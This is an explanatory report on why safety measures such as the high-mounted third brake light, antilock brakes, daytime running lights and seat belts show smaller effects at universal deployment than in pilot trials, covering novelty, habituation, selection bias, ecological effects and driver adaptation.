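# Why safety interventions lose effect between pilot studies and universal deployment

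## What a pilot measures and why its effect can shrink

A third brake light, mounted high in the centre of a car's rear, cut rear-impact crashes by about a third in fleet trials but by only 4.3 percent in the long run, about an eighth of the trial effect. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998), an evaluation for the US road-safety agency, gives both figures. The lamp was still worth its price.

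Safety measures often start with a pilot, a trial on a limited group. Some later reach universal deployment, when nearly everyone concerned has the measure. Between the two stages, coverage rises, meaning the share of people, vehicles or items that have the measure at a given time. Whoever decides to require a measure for everyone needs to know what it will do at universal deployment, but usually has evidence only from the pilot. Road-safety agencies and hospitals have faced this problem for decades. Companies and regulators now face it with labels on AI-generated content, warnings in AI assistants and refusals by AI models.

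An effect can shrink for several unrelated reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If people have stopped noticing a warning, a new design may help. But if the pilot drew unusually keen volunteers, the warning may be fine and the forecast based on the pilot was too high.

### Points and percentages

An effect size compares outcomes in a group with the measure and a group without it. For outcomes that either happen or do not, two common ways to state it are the difference between the two rates, in *percentage points*, and the *relative* change, which is that difference as a share of the rate without the measure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the standard guidance on reporting randomised trials, recommends reporting both and illustrates them with a trial on newborns. Among babies treated early, 31.9 percent had died or still depended on oxygen at their original due date,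 compared with 38.2 percent of those treated late or only if needed, a reduction of 6.3 percentage points, or 16 percent in relative terms.

The choice between absolute and relative measures affects how much of an effect seems to have been lost. In a hypothetical pilot of a warning, 40 percent of people make a dangerous mistake without it and 20 percent with it. Years later, in the general population, the rates are 10 percent and 5 percent. The absolute effect has fallen by three quarters, from 20 percentage points to 5, but the relative effect is unchanged because the warning still halves mistakes. Both descriptions are correct. The absolute effect shrank because the later population made fewer mistakes even without the warning.

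Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with a set of 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial that two large US government units had run. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points (33.4 percent) in the journal trials and 1.4 points (8.0 percent) in the government trials. The government effect was therefore about a sixth of the journal effect in percentage points and about a quarter in relative terms. These fractions differ because take-up without a nudge was lower in the government trials. The averages imply that it was about 17 or 18 percent there, compared with roughly 26 percent in the journal trials.

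Relative effects tend to vary less between settings than differences in percentage points, which depend on how common the outcome was to begin with. But the percentage-point difference is the better guide to how many accidents a measure will prevent. According to the CONSORT guidance, both clinicians and lay people overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026) cites reviews in which only 8 to 20 percent of trial reports gave both figures.

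### Novelty and habituation

A novelty effect is the extra response that a measure gets because it is new or rare, and it fades with time since the measure was introduced. Suppose an office puts up a sign by the lift urging people to take the stairs. For a week or two people talk about the sign, and some take the stairs. By the third month nobody mentions it, and a colleague who comes back from long leave and sees it for the first time will probably take the lift like everyone else. The response depends on how long ago the measure was introduced, even for someone seeing it for the first time.

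Habituation is a decline in a person's response to a signal as they encounter it repeatedly. If habituation were the cause in the office, the returning colleague would respond to the sign as strongly as the others did at first, because the colleague had not seen it before.

Advertising research shows one way to isolate the effect of past exposure. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measures "ads blindness", a fall in people's tendency to click on search advertisements. One group of users gets a changed version of the ads for months. Each day, a new random group, whose members have almost always had the old version, also gets the changed version. Both groups see the same version on the same date but differ in past exposure, so season and time since launch cannot explain a difference between them. Across ten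 such changes, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. Where the ads were better, people became more willing to click, so part of the effect of repetition is that people learn whether a signal deserves a response.

Laboratory work on habituation is much older, and its basic findings are unusually settled. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) review them in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. When a signal is repeated, the response to it declines towards a floor that may be above zero, and the decline is generally faster when the signal comes more often. If the signal stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline becomes faster or deeper, and some of it can last for days or weeks.

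A change of signal should also bring the response back. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* calls this a "litmus test" and describes an experiment in which rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber. Their responses declined over half an hour. When the light moved to the rear, they responded more than they had at baseline, so tiredness does not explain the decline. The test is weaker outside the laboratory, because a redesigned warning is also new, and a novelty effect would raise the response too. Recovery after rest is clearer evidence of habituation, because an old signal that works again after a month's absence is no newer than it was before.

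Online experimenters use the word "novelty" differently. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) measures it by each user's own days of exposure, which is closer to what this report would call habituation. One of its examples fits neither idea well. On a Microsoft news page, a button that had led to the Outlook mail site was changed to open a mail program, and clicks on it rose by 28 percent. The increase then shrank rapidly from day to day. Most likely, people kept clicking because they expected the old site, and stopped once they understood the change. Microsoft ended the experiment early. A falling curve alone is therefore poor evidence of what caused the fall. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) makes the same point about an algorithm built to detect novelty, because an experiment that happens to start on a weekend can produce a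 very similar trend.

### Selection and ecological effects

Selection means that the people, sites or results in a pilot differ from those at scale in a way that changes the measured effect. If a gym first offers a new class to members who ask for it, attendance will be good. When the class goes on everybody's timetable, average attendance drops, even though the original members come as often as before. A sign of selection is that a later group responds less from its first day, while the early group's response holds steady. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* found this problem in home energy-saving programmes, where forecasts from the first ten trials substantially overstated the effect at the next 101 sites.

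Results can be selected too. If ten teams test ten equally good measures, the one with the luckiest result looks best and is most likely to reach a journal or a minister. Its estimated effect is then too high even before deployment. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap in their data to selective publication, which small trials made worse.

An ecological effect is a change in a measure's effect caused by its surroundings, such as other signals, other people's adaptation or its own coverage. For a long time, motorcycles stood out because they were the only vehicles that used lights by day. Cavallo and Pinto's *Evaluation of Motorcycle Conspicuity in a Car DRL Environment* describes how riders are losing that advantage as more cars use daytime lights. In the experiment behind *Are car daytime running lights detrimental to motorcycle conspicuity?*, 24 people saw photographs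 of city traffic, each for a quarter of a second, and had to spot motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. They detected motorcycles less well when the cars had their lights on. This loss didn't depend on habituation, because the car lights competed with the motorcycle's lamp within a single glance. An ecological effect of this kind depends on coverage, so at any given date it should be larger in a town where many cars use daytime lights than in a town where few do, for new and experienced drivers alike.

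Higher coverage can also help. *Controlling Endemic Cholera with Oral Vaccines* (Longini, Nizam and colleagues, 2007) used records from a vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, where the share of eligible people who were vaccinated varied by locality.

| Coverage among eligible people | Cases per 1,000 unvaccinated people | Cases per 1,000 vaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| 14 percent | 7.0 | 2.7 |
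| 58 percent | 1.5 | 1.3 |

*Cholera cases over 180 days in the localities with the lowest and highest coverage.*

Where more people had the vaccine, fewer people fell ill among both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated, because each vaccinated person also makes infection less likely for the neighbours. But the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same place shrank from 4.3 cases per 1,000 at the lowest coverage to 0.2 at the highest, partly because there was less cholera left to prevent. The relative reduction was also small at the highest coverage, at 14 percent, which Longini and colleagues attribute to the small number of cases there. When a measure also protects people who don't have it, a comparison inside one community can show a much smaller effect even as fewer people there fall ill.

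During an ordinary launch, time since introduction, each person's exposures and coverage all rise together, so a single national curve cannot separate their effects. Staggered start dates help to separate them. In a stepped-wedge trial, clusters such as hospitals adopt the measure at randomly chosen dates until all have it, so on any one date some have used it for a year and others for a month. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) separates exposure time, counted from a cluster's own start, from calendar time, counted from a fixed date. If analysts instead assume a constant, immediate effect, their estimate can be badly wrong and may even converge on a value with the opposite sign from the true average effect. According to *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (2026), many of the service and behaviour changes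 tested in these trials have effects that build up or wear off. Exposure time is still a coarse measure of habituation, because one doctor may see five alerts a month while another in the same hospital sees five hundred.

### When nothing has decayed

Fifth, the two studies may have measured different things. The brake-light trials originally reported 48 to 54 percent fewer crashes, but they counted only crashes in which the driver in front was braking. Those make up about two thirds of rear impacts, and the lamp cannot prevent the others, so the tr ​ials' results imply a 35 percent reduction in all rear impacts. Comparing the original figure with the later national one would therefore exaggerate the real decline. The trials also relied on crashes reported by participants, while the national figures came from police records. Kahane and Hertz thought such differences could hardly explain the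 whole decline.

To check whether an intervention lost effect, researchers can score the pilot and the deployment study on the same outcome, against the same kind of comparison group. If the gap between the results disappears, the differences in outcome and comparison group explain the apparent decay.

### An accounting formula

These losses can occur together, and it helps to enter them on separate lines:

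**effect at scale = (pilot estimate − overestimate) × population factor × exposure factor × coverage factor**

This report introduces the formula to keep the losses separate; it is not an established model. The *overestimate* is the part of the pilot's result that came from luck and from selecting lucky results. The *population factor* is the effect among the people and sites at scale, divided by the effect among those in the pilot. The *exposure factor* is the share of the effect that remains after time and repetition. It combines novelty and habituation because they often can't be distinguished in field records. The *coverage factor* accounts for the ecological effects. The formula has no term for measurement differences because an analyst has to convert both figures to the same measure before using it.

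Suppose that a pilot finds 20 points more safe behaviour with a warning than without it, and that 5 of those points were luck. People at scale respond nine tenths as strongly as the volunteers did. Time and repetition leave 60 percent of the response, and more crowded surroundings leave 80 percent of what remains:

(20 − 5) × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 6.5 points

About a third of the original figure remains, although each of the three factors removes less than half. The result is also quite sensitive to the guessed value of each factor. If each could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the result ranges from 4.2 to 9.5 points.

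Factors can exceed one. Sadeghi and colleagues use "primacy" for engagement that grows as people adopt a new feature, and this would give an exposure factor above one. The cholera vaccine has a coverage factor above one when the comparison is with a place that has no vaccine. Factors can also interact. When more cars carry a lamp, each driver sees it more often, so higher coverage speeds up habituation. Even an accurate exposure factor from a low-coverage study may therefore be too high for universal deployment.

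### Measures that need attention and measures that do not

A brake light prevents a crash only if the driver behind notices it and brakes. Like warnings, labels and alerts, it is an *attention-based* measure. An airbag is an *automatic* measure because it inflates whether or not anyone is paying attention. A vaccine is also automatic once a person has had it.

Injury researchers have long made a similar distinction. *Pedestrian Injury and Human Behaviour* contrasts "active" countermeasures, meaning education and the enforcement of road rules, with "passive" ones, meaning engineering such as changes to the roadway. A traffic light at a crossing counts as engineering, but *Environmental measures to improve pedestrian safety in low- and middle-income countries* notes that its effect varies with how well road users comply. Here the traffic light is classed as attention-based, because a driver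 who does not look at it gets no benefit from it. A car that sounds an alarm and then brakes by itself combines both kinds of measure.

The distinction between attention-based and automatic measures helps test these explanations. Habituation should weaken attention-based measures but not the action of automatic ones. The same is true of fading novelty, to the extent that novelty works by drawing the eye. Selection, chance results in the pilot, mismatched measurements and changes in the surroundings can reduce the apparent effect of either kind. If an automatic measure lost as much of its effect between its pilot and universal deployment as the brake light did, habituation to a signal could not be the reason.

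## Vehicle safety: fleet trials against national crash records

The effect of the third brake light is unusually well documented because the US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), planned from the start to keep measuring it. In 1983 the agency issued the rule requiring the lamp on new cars from September 1985, along with an evaluation plan. According to Kahane's *The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (1987), the agency warned in the plan that the effect might change as more cars had the lamp.

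### The fleet trials

NHTSA's first large trial used taxis in Washington. TR News' *Rear Guard* (1989) describes a fleet of 2,100 cabs in four groups. One group had the high central lamp, another had a pair of high-mounted brake and turn lights, a third had rearranged conventional lights, and the fourth kept its original equipment. Drivers reported every crash and whether they had been braking. Cabs with the central lamp had 54 percent fewer rear impacts while braking per million miles than the unaltered cabs.

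When a trial compares several designs, the best result may be partly luck, so the agency ran a second trial on other cars. Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1980) followed 5,400 telephone-company cars, half of them with the lamp, for 12 months and 55 million miles, and found a 53 percent reduction. *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems* (Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick, 1981) found that New York taxis with a central lamp had about half as many rear-end collisions as ordinary taxis. *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data* (Kahane, 1989) puts the average reduction in the New York trial at 51 percent. The three trials' results convert to reductions of 36, 35 and 34 percent in rear impacts of every kind.

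Chance explains little of the later drop in effectiveness. Three trials with different cars and two sponsors agreed closely, although they rested on few crashes. Kahane's 1987 study had 1,571 lamp-equipped cars with rear damage, about 15 times as many as the fleet trials, which implies that the trials had only about a hundred. By a rough calculation, counts of that size leave a 35 percent reduction uncertain by 15 points or more in either direction, which is still far too little to account for the long-term figure of 4.3 percent.

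Keen volunteers are also an unlikely explanation, because the lamp acts on the driver behind, who had not joined any trial. For the same reason, the trials could hardly detect habituation. The few thousand equipped cars were a tiny part of the traffic in several large cities, so most drivers would have seen the lamp only occasionally. The trials therefore showed how people respond to a rare signal, and running them for five years instead of one would not have changed this.

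An older experiment raises the possibility that almost any unusual light would have reduced crashes. In *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974), San Francisco taxis with a central amber light that signaled deceleration had a rear-end collision rate 60.6 percent below that of ordinary cabs. NHTSA later tested high lamps that flashed to signal deceleration, again on San Francisco taxis, and according to TR News the added signal did not prevent any more crashes. The amber light may therefore have worked because of its position or because hardly any other vehicle had one, and trials with small fleets cannot distinguish between these explanations.

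### The first national estimates

Once the lamp was standard, the estimates were much lower. Kahane first used police reports from the summer of 1986 in 50 areas across the country. Cars with the lamp had about 15 percent fewer rear impacts than cars without it, with confidence bounds at least as wide as 7 to 22 percent. He then used 1987 records from 11 states, which included more than 80,000 cars with the lamp that other vehicles had hit from behind. About a quarter of cars on the road had the lamp that year, and the reduction was 11.3 percent, with bounds of 8.8 to 13.8 percent. A Canadian government study of the same year found a reduction of 10.5 percent.

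In *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, Farmer (1996) then used insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 and found a reduction of only 5 percent. The estimates up to this point came from drivers' own reports, police files and insurers, and each study had its own method, so the apparent steady decline may reflect these differences.

Kahane and Hertz therefore built a single series from police-reported crashes in eight states, using the same method throughout. The data covered every year from 1986 to 1995, except in Virginia, where records began in 1987.

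Their basic calculation needs only four numbers. These are from Florida in 1987:

| Model year | Rear impacts | Other crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, without the lamp | 6,773 | 22,959 |
| 1986, with the lamp | 7,161 | 25,989 |

*Cars in Florida crashes in 1987, by model year.*

Nobody knows how far these cars travelled, so their other crashes serve as a proxy for exposure to traffic, assuming the lamp does not affect those crashes. The 1986 models had 25,989 / 22,959 = 1.132 times as many other crashes as the 1985 models. If the lamp had no effect, they should also have had 1.132 times as many rear impacts, or 7,667. They had 7,161, about 7 percent fewer.

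### Correcting for the age of the cars

That 7 percent depends heavily on which model year the 1986 cars are compared with. They had 4 percent fewer rear impacts than expected when compared with 1984 models. They had 2 percent more when compared with 1983 models and 20 percent more when compared with 1980 models, and a brake light cannot have caused this variation.

The cause is what Kahane and Hertz call the vehicle age effect. As cars get older, rear impacts make up a smaller share of their crashes. In Florida between 1986 and 1995, the share was 23.4 percent for new cars and 18.7 percent for ten-year-old ones. Old cars may pass to younger and more aggressive drivers, who more often run into something themselves, or to places with less traffic. Their owners may also not report minor bumps. Because of this effect, the newer car in a comparison would normally have the larger share of rear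 impacts, which hides part of the lamp's benefit.

In the 1989 report, Kahane corrected for age with a straight line. For Florida it was:

**apparent reduction (percent) = 14.09 − 4.88 × age difference in years**

If the cars had not differed in age, the reduction would be about 14 percent, twice the figure from the simple table. But the line gives each year of age the same effect, while ten years of records showed that the effect varies as a car gets older. In Florida, ageing barely changes the mix of crashes while a car is nearly new. Between about the fourth and ninth years, it lowers the odds that a crash is a rear impact by 4 to 5 percent a year, and after that the yearly change becomes smaller again.

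In 1987, the cars on either side of the change to the new lamp were all nearly new, so the straight-line age correction was too large. On the later curve, the difference between a one-year-old and a two-year-old car in Florida is only about 1.5 percent. Using that correction, the 7 percent from the table becomes about 8 percent instead of 14, before allowing for older cars whose owners had added a lamp. Across the states, Kahane and Hertz estimate 8.5 percent for 1987. They attribute the difference from the earlier 11.3 percent mainly to the better age correction, so that part of the apparent decline was unrelated to drivers.

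The Dutch researcher Theeuwes and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz objected to the age correction itself. Theeuwes argued that nobody had convincingly explained the age effect and that it might disappear with better accident records. Kahane and Hertz replied that an effect clear in the data needs a correction even if its cause is unknown. They also tested their method on pairs of model years that had the same lamps, such as 1983 and 1984. A sound method should find no difference between such years, and theirs found an average difference of about 0.2 percent, unfavorable to the lamp.

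The lamp's effect also shows in the uncorrected records. In Florida's 1992 crashes, the share of rear impacts rises with each model year from 20.2 percent for 1983 models to 22.9 percent for 1985 models. It falls to 22.5 percent for 1986 models, the first with the lamp, and then starts to rise again.

### How much the effect fell after launch

Kahane and Hertz made their main estimates with the age curve. In an appendix, they also used a simpler method that draws on much less of the data. It needs no curve because it compares cars of the same age in neighbouring years, such as five-year-old 1986 models in 1991 and five-year-old 1985 models in 1990. In each case, cars one year older supply the other crashes.

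| Year of crash | Main method (95 percent bounds) | Same-age method |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5.1 (2.5 to 7.7) | 5.0 |
| 1987 | 8.5 (6.1 to 10.9) | 6.9 |
| 1988 | 7.2 (4.8 to 9.5) | 4.4 |
| 1989–95 | 4.3 (2.9 to 5.8) | 4.8 |

*Reduction in all rear impacts, in percent, for cars with the third brake light in eight US states.*

By the main method, the effect halved between 1987 and the 1989–1995 period. This is the only part of the decline from the fleet trials to the long-term figure for which the states, type of record and calculation all stayed the same. The 4.2-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

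The same-age method gives weaker evidence of a decline. Its estimate falls from 6.9 to 4.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and its figure for 1988 is already below the later average. Kahane and Hertz consider the two sets of estimates consistent and trust the main ones more. But the equipped cars of 1987 were all nearly new, while those of the 1990s were mostly older, so an error in the age curve could look like a decline in the lamp's effect. The effect probably fell after 1987, by between 2 and 4 percentage points.

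Most of the loss occurred between the fleet trials and the 1987 estimate. That estimate, 8.5 percent, is about a quarter of the 35 percent from the fleet trials, and the long-term figure is about half of the 1987 estimate. In the accounting formula, the exposure and coverage factors together would be about 0.5 for the period after 1987. The remaining factor of about a quarter covers the change from fleet trials to national records, when the type of data changed along with other conditions.

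Some of that first step may reflect a difference in measurement. The fleet drivers reported every contact, including some that caused no damage, whereas Kahane notes that police-reported crashes usually involved at least several hundred dollars' worth of damage. If the lamp mainly prevents gentle bumps, the trials would have found a larger effect. The national records show little sign that the lamp works better in milder crashes. From 1989 to 1995 it prevented 4.3 percent of rear impacts with property damage only and 4.0 percent of those with injuries, and it may have done slightly better in crashes where a vehicle needed towing. These figures cannot rule out a much larger effect on bumps too small for a police report. Fleet drivers also knew which cars had the new lamp, which may have influenced what they reported.

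### Testing the explanations

Both methods give the lamp a smaller effect in 1986 than in 1987, although 1986 should have been its best year if it worked mainly because it was new. Kahane and Hertz call this the one finding that differs from expectations. The difference may be due to chance, since it just misses the usual threshold for significance under their more cautious margins of error. Drivers may also have needed some months to learn what the lamp meant, in which case their response would have risen before it fell, but there is no direct evidence for this. The 15 percent figure from the summer 1986 study fits the novelty explanation better, but the later estimate for that year uses about 25 times as many crash records.

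The results after 1989 are evidence against the idea that each additional lamp made the others less noticeable. If it had, the effect should have kept shrinking as the lamp spread from about a quarter of cars on the road in 1987 to most of them by 1995. The main method does show a further decline of about a quarter of a percentage point a year from 1989 to 1995, but that is within the range of chance. The yearly same-age estimates rose from 1.9 percent in 1989 to 7.6 percent in 1995, though they varied considerably in between.

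A fall in the lamp's effect over two or three years to a level above zero resembles habituation in the laboratory, and by 1989 a regular driver must have seen the lamp thousands of times. But the curve would look the same if a novelty effect had faded by then, or if the lamp had an advantage while it was rare that disappeared once it became fairly common.

Newer drivers offer a crude way to distinguish habituation from novelty. If habituation was responsible, someone who started driving in 1992 should respond more strongly to the lamp than someone who had driven since 1986, because they had spent less time behind cars fitted with it. Kahane and Hertz estimated the lamp's effect from 1989 to 1995 by the age of the driver who ran into the car in front. The estimated reduction in crashes was 5.8 percent for drivers aged 15 to 24, 5.7 percent for those aged 25 to 54, and 6.1 percent for older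 drivers. These results don't support habituation, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because many of the youngest group had already been driving for years and a few weeks in traffic may be enough to get used to a lamp. The estimates for young drivers also vary by state, from an increase of 4 percent in Maryland to a reduction of 9 percent in Utah.

Light trucks (pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles) got the lamp between the 1991 and 1994 model years, when the public already knew it from cars. Their rear impacts fell by 5.0 percent, close to the long-term figure for cars, with no sign of a large early benefit. We would expect this if the extra response depended on how familiar drivers were with the signal rather than on how new the vehicle was. However, the bounds run from 0.3 to 9.4 percent, so the result is also consistent with an early effect as large as that of 1987.

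The type of crash matters more. In 1987 the lamp seemed to work best in pile-ups, reducing the risk of a hit from behind by 14.6 percent in crashes of three or more vehicles and by 9.8 percent in crashes of two. Kahane suggested that drivers could see the lamp of the car two places ahead through the windows of the car between. From 1989 to 1995 the lamp reduced the risk less in crashes of three or more vehicles (2.5 percent) than in crashes of two (5.5 percent). The straight-line age correction inflated the 1987 figures, but that would not explain why the order changed.

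Kahane and Hertz offer two explanations for the reversal. Once the lamps became familiar, drivers may have stopped noticing the one two cars ahead first, because a lamp directly in front is harder to ignore. Alternatively, taller vehicles and darker windows may have blocked the view of the more distant lamp. The second explanation would be an ecological effect, unrelated to how drivers respond to a lamp they can see.

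The lamp also seems to be less effective around other lights. From 1989 to 1995 it prevented 6.1 percent of rear impacts away from traffic signals and 1.8 percent near them. The reduction was 4.7 percent in daylight and 2.3 percent in the dark or at dawn and dusk. In the two NHTSA fleet trials, the lamp had done best at night and in twilight, according to TR News. But the trials had few crashes to divide by time of day, so they are weak evidence that the lamp stood out most in the dark when it was unfamiliar and lost the most effect there once it became common.

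### What the comparison leaves out

All the national estimates compare cars with the lamp and cars without it in the same year. They therefore miss any change in risk that both groups share, and any change among the unequipped cars distorts the estimates.

Suppose a given number of cars had 100 rear impacts a year before the lamp existed. The new lamps then make drivers more careful behind every car, so unequipped cars have 96 impacts and equipped cars have 92. Comparing the two groups shows a reduction of about 4 percent, although equipped cars have 8 percent fewer impacts than they would have had without the lamp. If drivers instead come to rely on the high lamp and react late when it is missing, unequipped cars might have 104 impacts while equipped cars still have 100. The comparison again shows a reduction of about 4 percent, although the lamp has prevented no impacts.

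In the Bangladesh cholera trial, comparing places with different coverage revealed this kind of shared benefit. Almost every US car model got the brake light in the same model year, so Kahane and Hertz had no low-coverage region for comparison. Nobody knows whether shared effects make their 4.3 percent estimate too high or too low.

### Benefits and costs

A measure that keeps an eighth of its trial effect can still be a good purchase. When all cars and light trucks have the lamp, Kahane and Hertz expect it to prevent 4.33 percent of rear impacts. Crashes of this type account for about 29 percent of the $52.1 billion a year in property damage from US road crashes, so the saving is:

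0.0433 × 0.2901 × $52.1 billion ≈ $655 million a year

Fitting and maintaining the lamps costs about $206 million a year, or $13.60 each for most vehicles, both in 1994 dollars. The lamps should prevent 58,000 to 70,000 injuries a year. They had no measurable effect on fatal crashes. In those crashes, the car in front was slowing or stopped much less often than in nonfatal crashes, and the vehicle behind was much more often going 55 miles per hour or faster.

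By these figures, the lamp would pay for itself in avoided property damage alone if it prevented about 1.4 percent of rear impacts. Even the lower bound of the long-term estimate, 2.9 percent, is about twice that. The calculation assumes that the difference in rear impacts between equipped and unequipped cars equals the number the lamps prevent.

NHTSA's official forecast of 1983 overestimated the lamp's effect but came close on the savings. The analysts assumed 33 percent fewer rear impacts, nearly eight times the later figure, and predicted savings of $434 million a year in 1982 dollars. That is about $670 million in 1994 dollars at the rate Kahane and Hertz use to convert the lamp's price, almost the same as their own estimate. The analysts also predicted only 40,000 fewer injuries. They were very cautious elsewhere, for example in assuming no benefit at all in rural crashes and a low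 average cost per damaged car, and this caution happened to offset the inflated effect. A measure with a thinner margin of benefit over cost, or one based on a less cautious forecast, could easily have turned out to be a mistake.

### Antilock brakes and driver adaptation

Antilock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops sooner. They work automatically, so habituation is not a concern, but drivers can change how they drive in response.

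Driver adaptation, or risk compensation, is a change in driving in response to a safety measure that uses up some of its benefit. Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) describes it with a simple formula:

**actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × change expected if nobody drives differently**

If *f* is zero, the measure works as the engineers expected. At −0.5, drivers' response cancels half the benefit, and at −1 it cancels all of it. Below −1 the measure does harm, and above zero drivers' response adds to the benefit. Evans puts *f* close to zero for seat belt laws.

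Antilock brakes performed well on test tracks, and one analysis of German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested this by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes. Some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. A summary of the project, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, dates the crash data to 1981–83 and lists six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

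Measured by the number of crashes, the Munich result implies an *f* of about −1. Evans puts *f* somewhat higher, between −1 and 0, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. Random assignment matters because riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy cars with antilock brakes, which could explain why German insurers found higher crash rates in those cars.

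Later American crash records also showed both gains and losses. Kahane and Dang, in *The long-term effect of Antilock Brake Systems (ABS) in passenger cars*, used records from 1995 to 2007 and found almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9 percent, but reductions in other fatal crashes offset this. ABS reduced nonfatal crashes by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009).

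It is doubtful that adaptation caused the American losses. In a roadside study, NHTSA researchers found no significant difference in speed between cars with and without antilock brakes, and concluded that adaptation could not explain the apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes. A follow-up by NHTSA also found no change in how people drove, especially in normal conditions. The Munich taxi drivers did seem to take less care, particularly on snow and ice, conditions that observers of ordinary traffic might rarely see. Taxi drivers also drive far more than most people, so they have more opportunity to learn what their brakes can do.

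For forecasting, knowing when the effect shrank is more useful than the dispute about why. With antilock brakes, the large drop came between the test track and the Munich taxi trial. That trial ran on public streets long enough for drivers to adapt, and it had already shown that the total number of crashes might not fall. In the brake light trials, everyone else on the road had to adapt, and only national deployment could show how they would respond.

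### Daytime lights and stability control

A motorcycle's daytime headlight loses effect for a different reason, which is that the cars around it are also lit. In the photograph experiment described earlier, lit cars weakened the headlight's effect within a single glance, so the loss does not require months of exposure. The third brake light's effect levelled off after 1989 even though coverage kept rising, but there is no reason to expect the motorcycle headlight's effect to do the same before nearly all cars are lit. A trial on streets with few lit cars would therefore overstate the headlight's later effect, even if the trial was long and the riders were representative.

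Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. It does not rely on the driver noticing anything, so it does not have to compete for attention with other cars that have the system. According to NHTSA figures, it was on a quarter or less of new cars and light trucks in model year 2004, and on 85 percent in the better-equipped of those two classes by 2009. Its relative effect on skidding crashes may well have held during that growth, but this is an inference from how the system works, with no series of yearly estimates to support it like the one for the brake light. If the effect did shrink, the most likely causes would be that drivers took corners faster because they trusted the system, or that early buyers differed from later ones.

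## Who takes part: early trials compared with later ones

Early users of a safety device often differ from later ones, and researchers have measured this difference for seat belts. For years most American drivers had a belt but didn't wear it, and those who did were already safer drivers. The safety researcher Leonard Evans called this tendency of safer-than-average drivers to take up belts first *selective recruitment*. Because these drivers crash less, early growth in belt use saves fewer lives than a simple forecast predicts.

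### Seat belts and the order of adoption

Evans's chapter *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) compiles seven comparisons of belted and unbelted drivers. Some come from Michigan before it had a belt law, when about 14 percent of drivers wore belts. Researchers photographed approaching cars, noted whether the driver was belted, and used the number plate to find the driver's record of crashes and violations. Other comparisons count the pedestrians and motorcyclists who died in collisions with each group of drivers, because a driver's belt doesn't protect them. Unbelted drivers had rates 28 to 86 percent higher than belted drivers on these measures, with an average difference of 53 percent.

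Suppose that a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 42 percent. Evans's chapter uses 41 percent, and NHTSA has long used about 45 percent for car drivers. If all drivers were equally risky, belts on half of them would prevent 21 percent of deaths. Now give the half who adopt first a risk of 1 each and the other half a risk of 1.53. Without belts, the average risk is (1 + 1.53) / 2 = 1.265. Belts on the first half remove 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 of it:

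0.21 / 1.265 = 16.6 percent of deaths

That leaves 1.055. When the riskier half put on belts too, they remove another 0.42 × 0.765 = 0.3213:

0.3213 / 1.055 = 30.5 percent of the remaining deaths

With equally risky drivers, the second step would have prevented only 26.6 percent. The last adopters therefore raise the effect. Evans's own model has no sharp line between two groups. It ranks drivers from the most to the least willing to wear a belt and lets risk rise gradually along the ranking. Starting from no belt use, the share of deaths prevented is:

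**F = E × u × (1 + k × u²) / (1 + k)**

Here *E* is the belt's effect on a wearer, *u* is the share of drivers wearing one, and *k* is 0.47, the value that reproduces the 53 percent difference in Michigan. The formula gives about two thirds of the simple forecast for the very first adopters, and the two are equal at full use.

| Change in belt use | Equal risk | Two groups | Evans's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
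| None to half | 21.0 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Half to all | 26.6 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| None to all | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

*Reduction in driver deaths, in percent, if a belt cuts its wearer's risk by 42 percent.*

Evans (1987), in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use*, calls the distortion relatively small, never more than 5.3 percent in either direction. That figure makes sense only as percentage points of all deaths. At 50 percent belt use the gap is 5 points, which is still almost a quarter of the simple forecast of 21 percent.

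In this calculation, the belt cuts every wearer's risk by 42 percent, and wearers differ only in their risk without it. Universal use prevents about 26 percent more deaths per thousand wearers than use by the first half of adopters alone. In the accounting formula, the population factor would be 1.265 for deaths prevented per wearer and exactly 1 for the relative reduction in risk.

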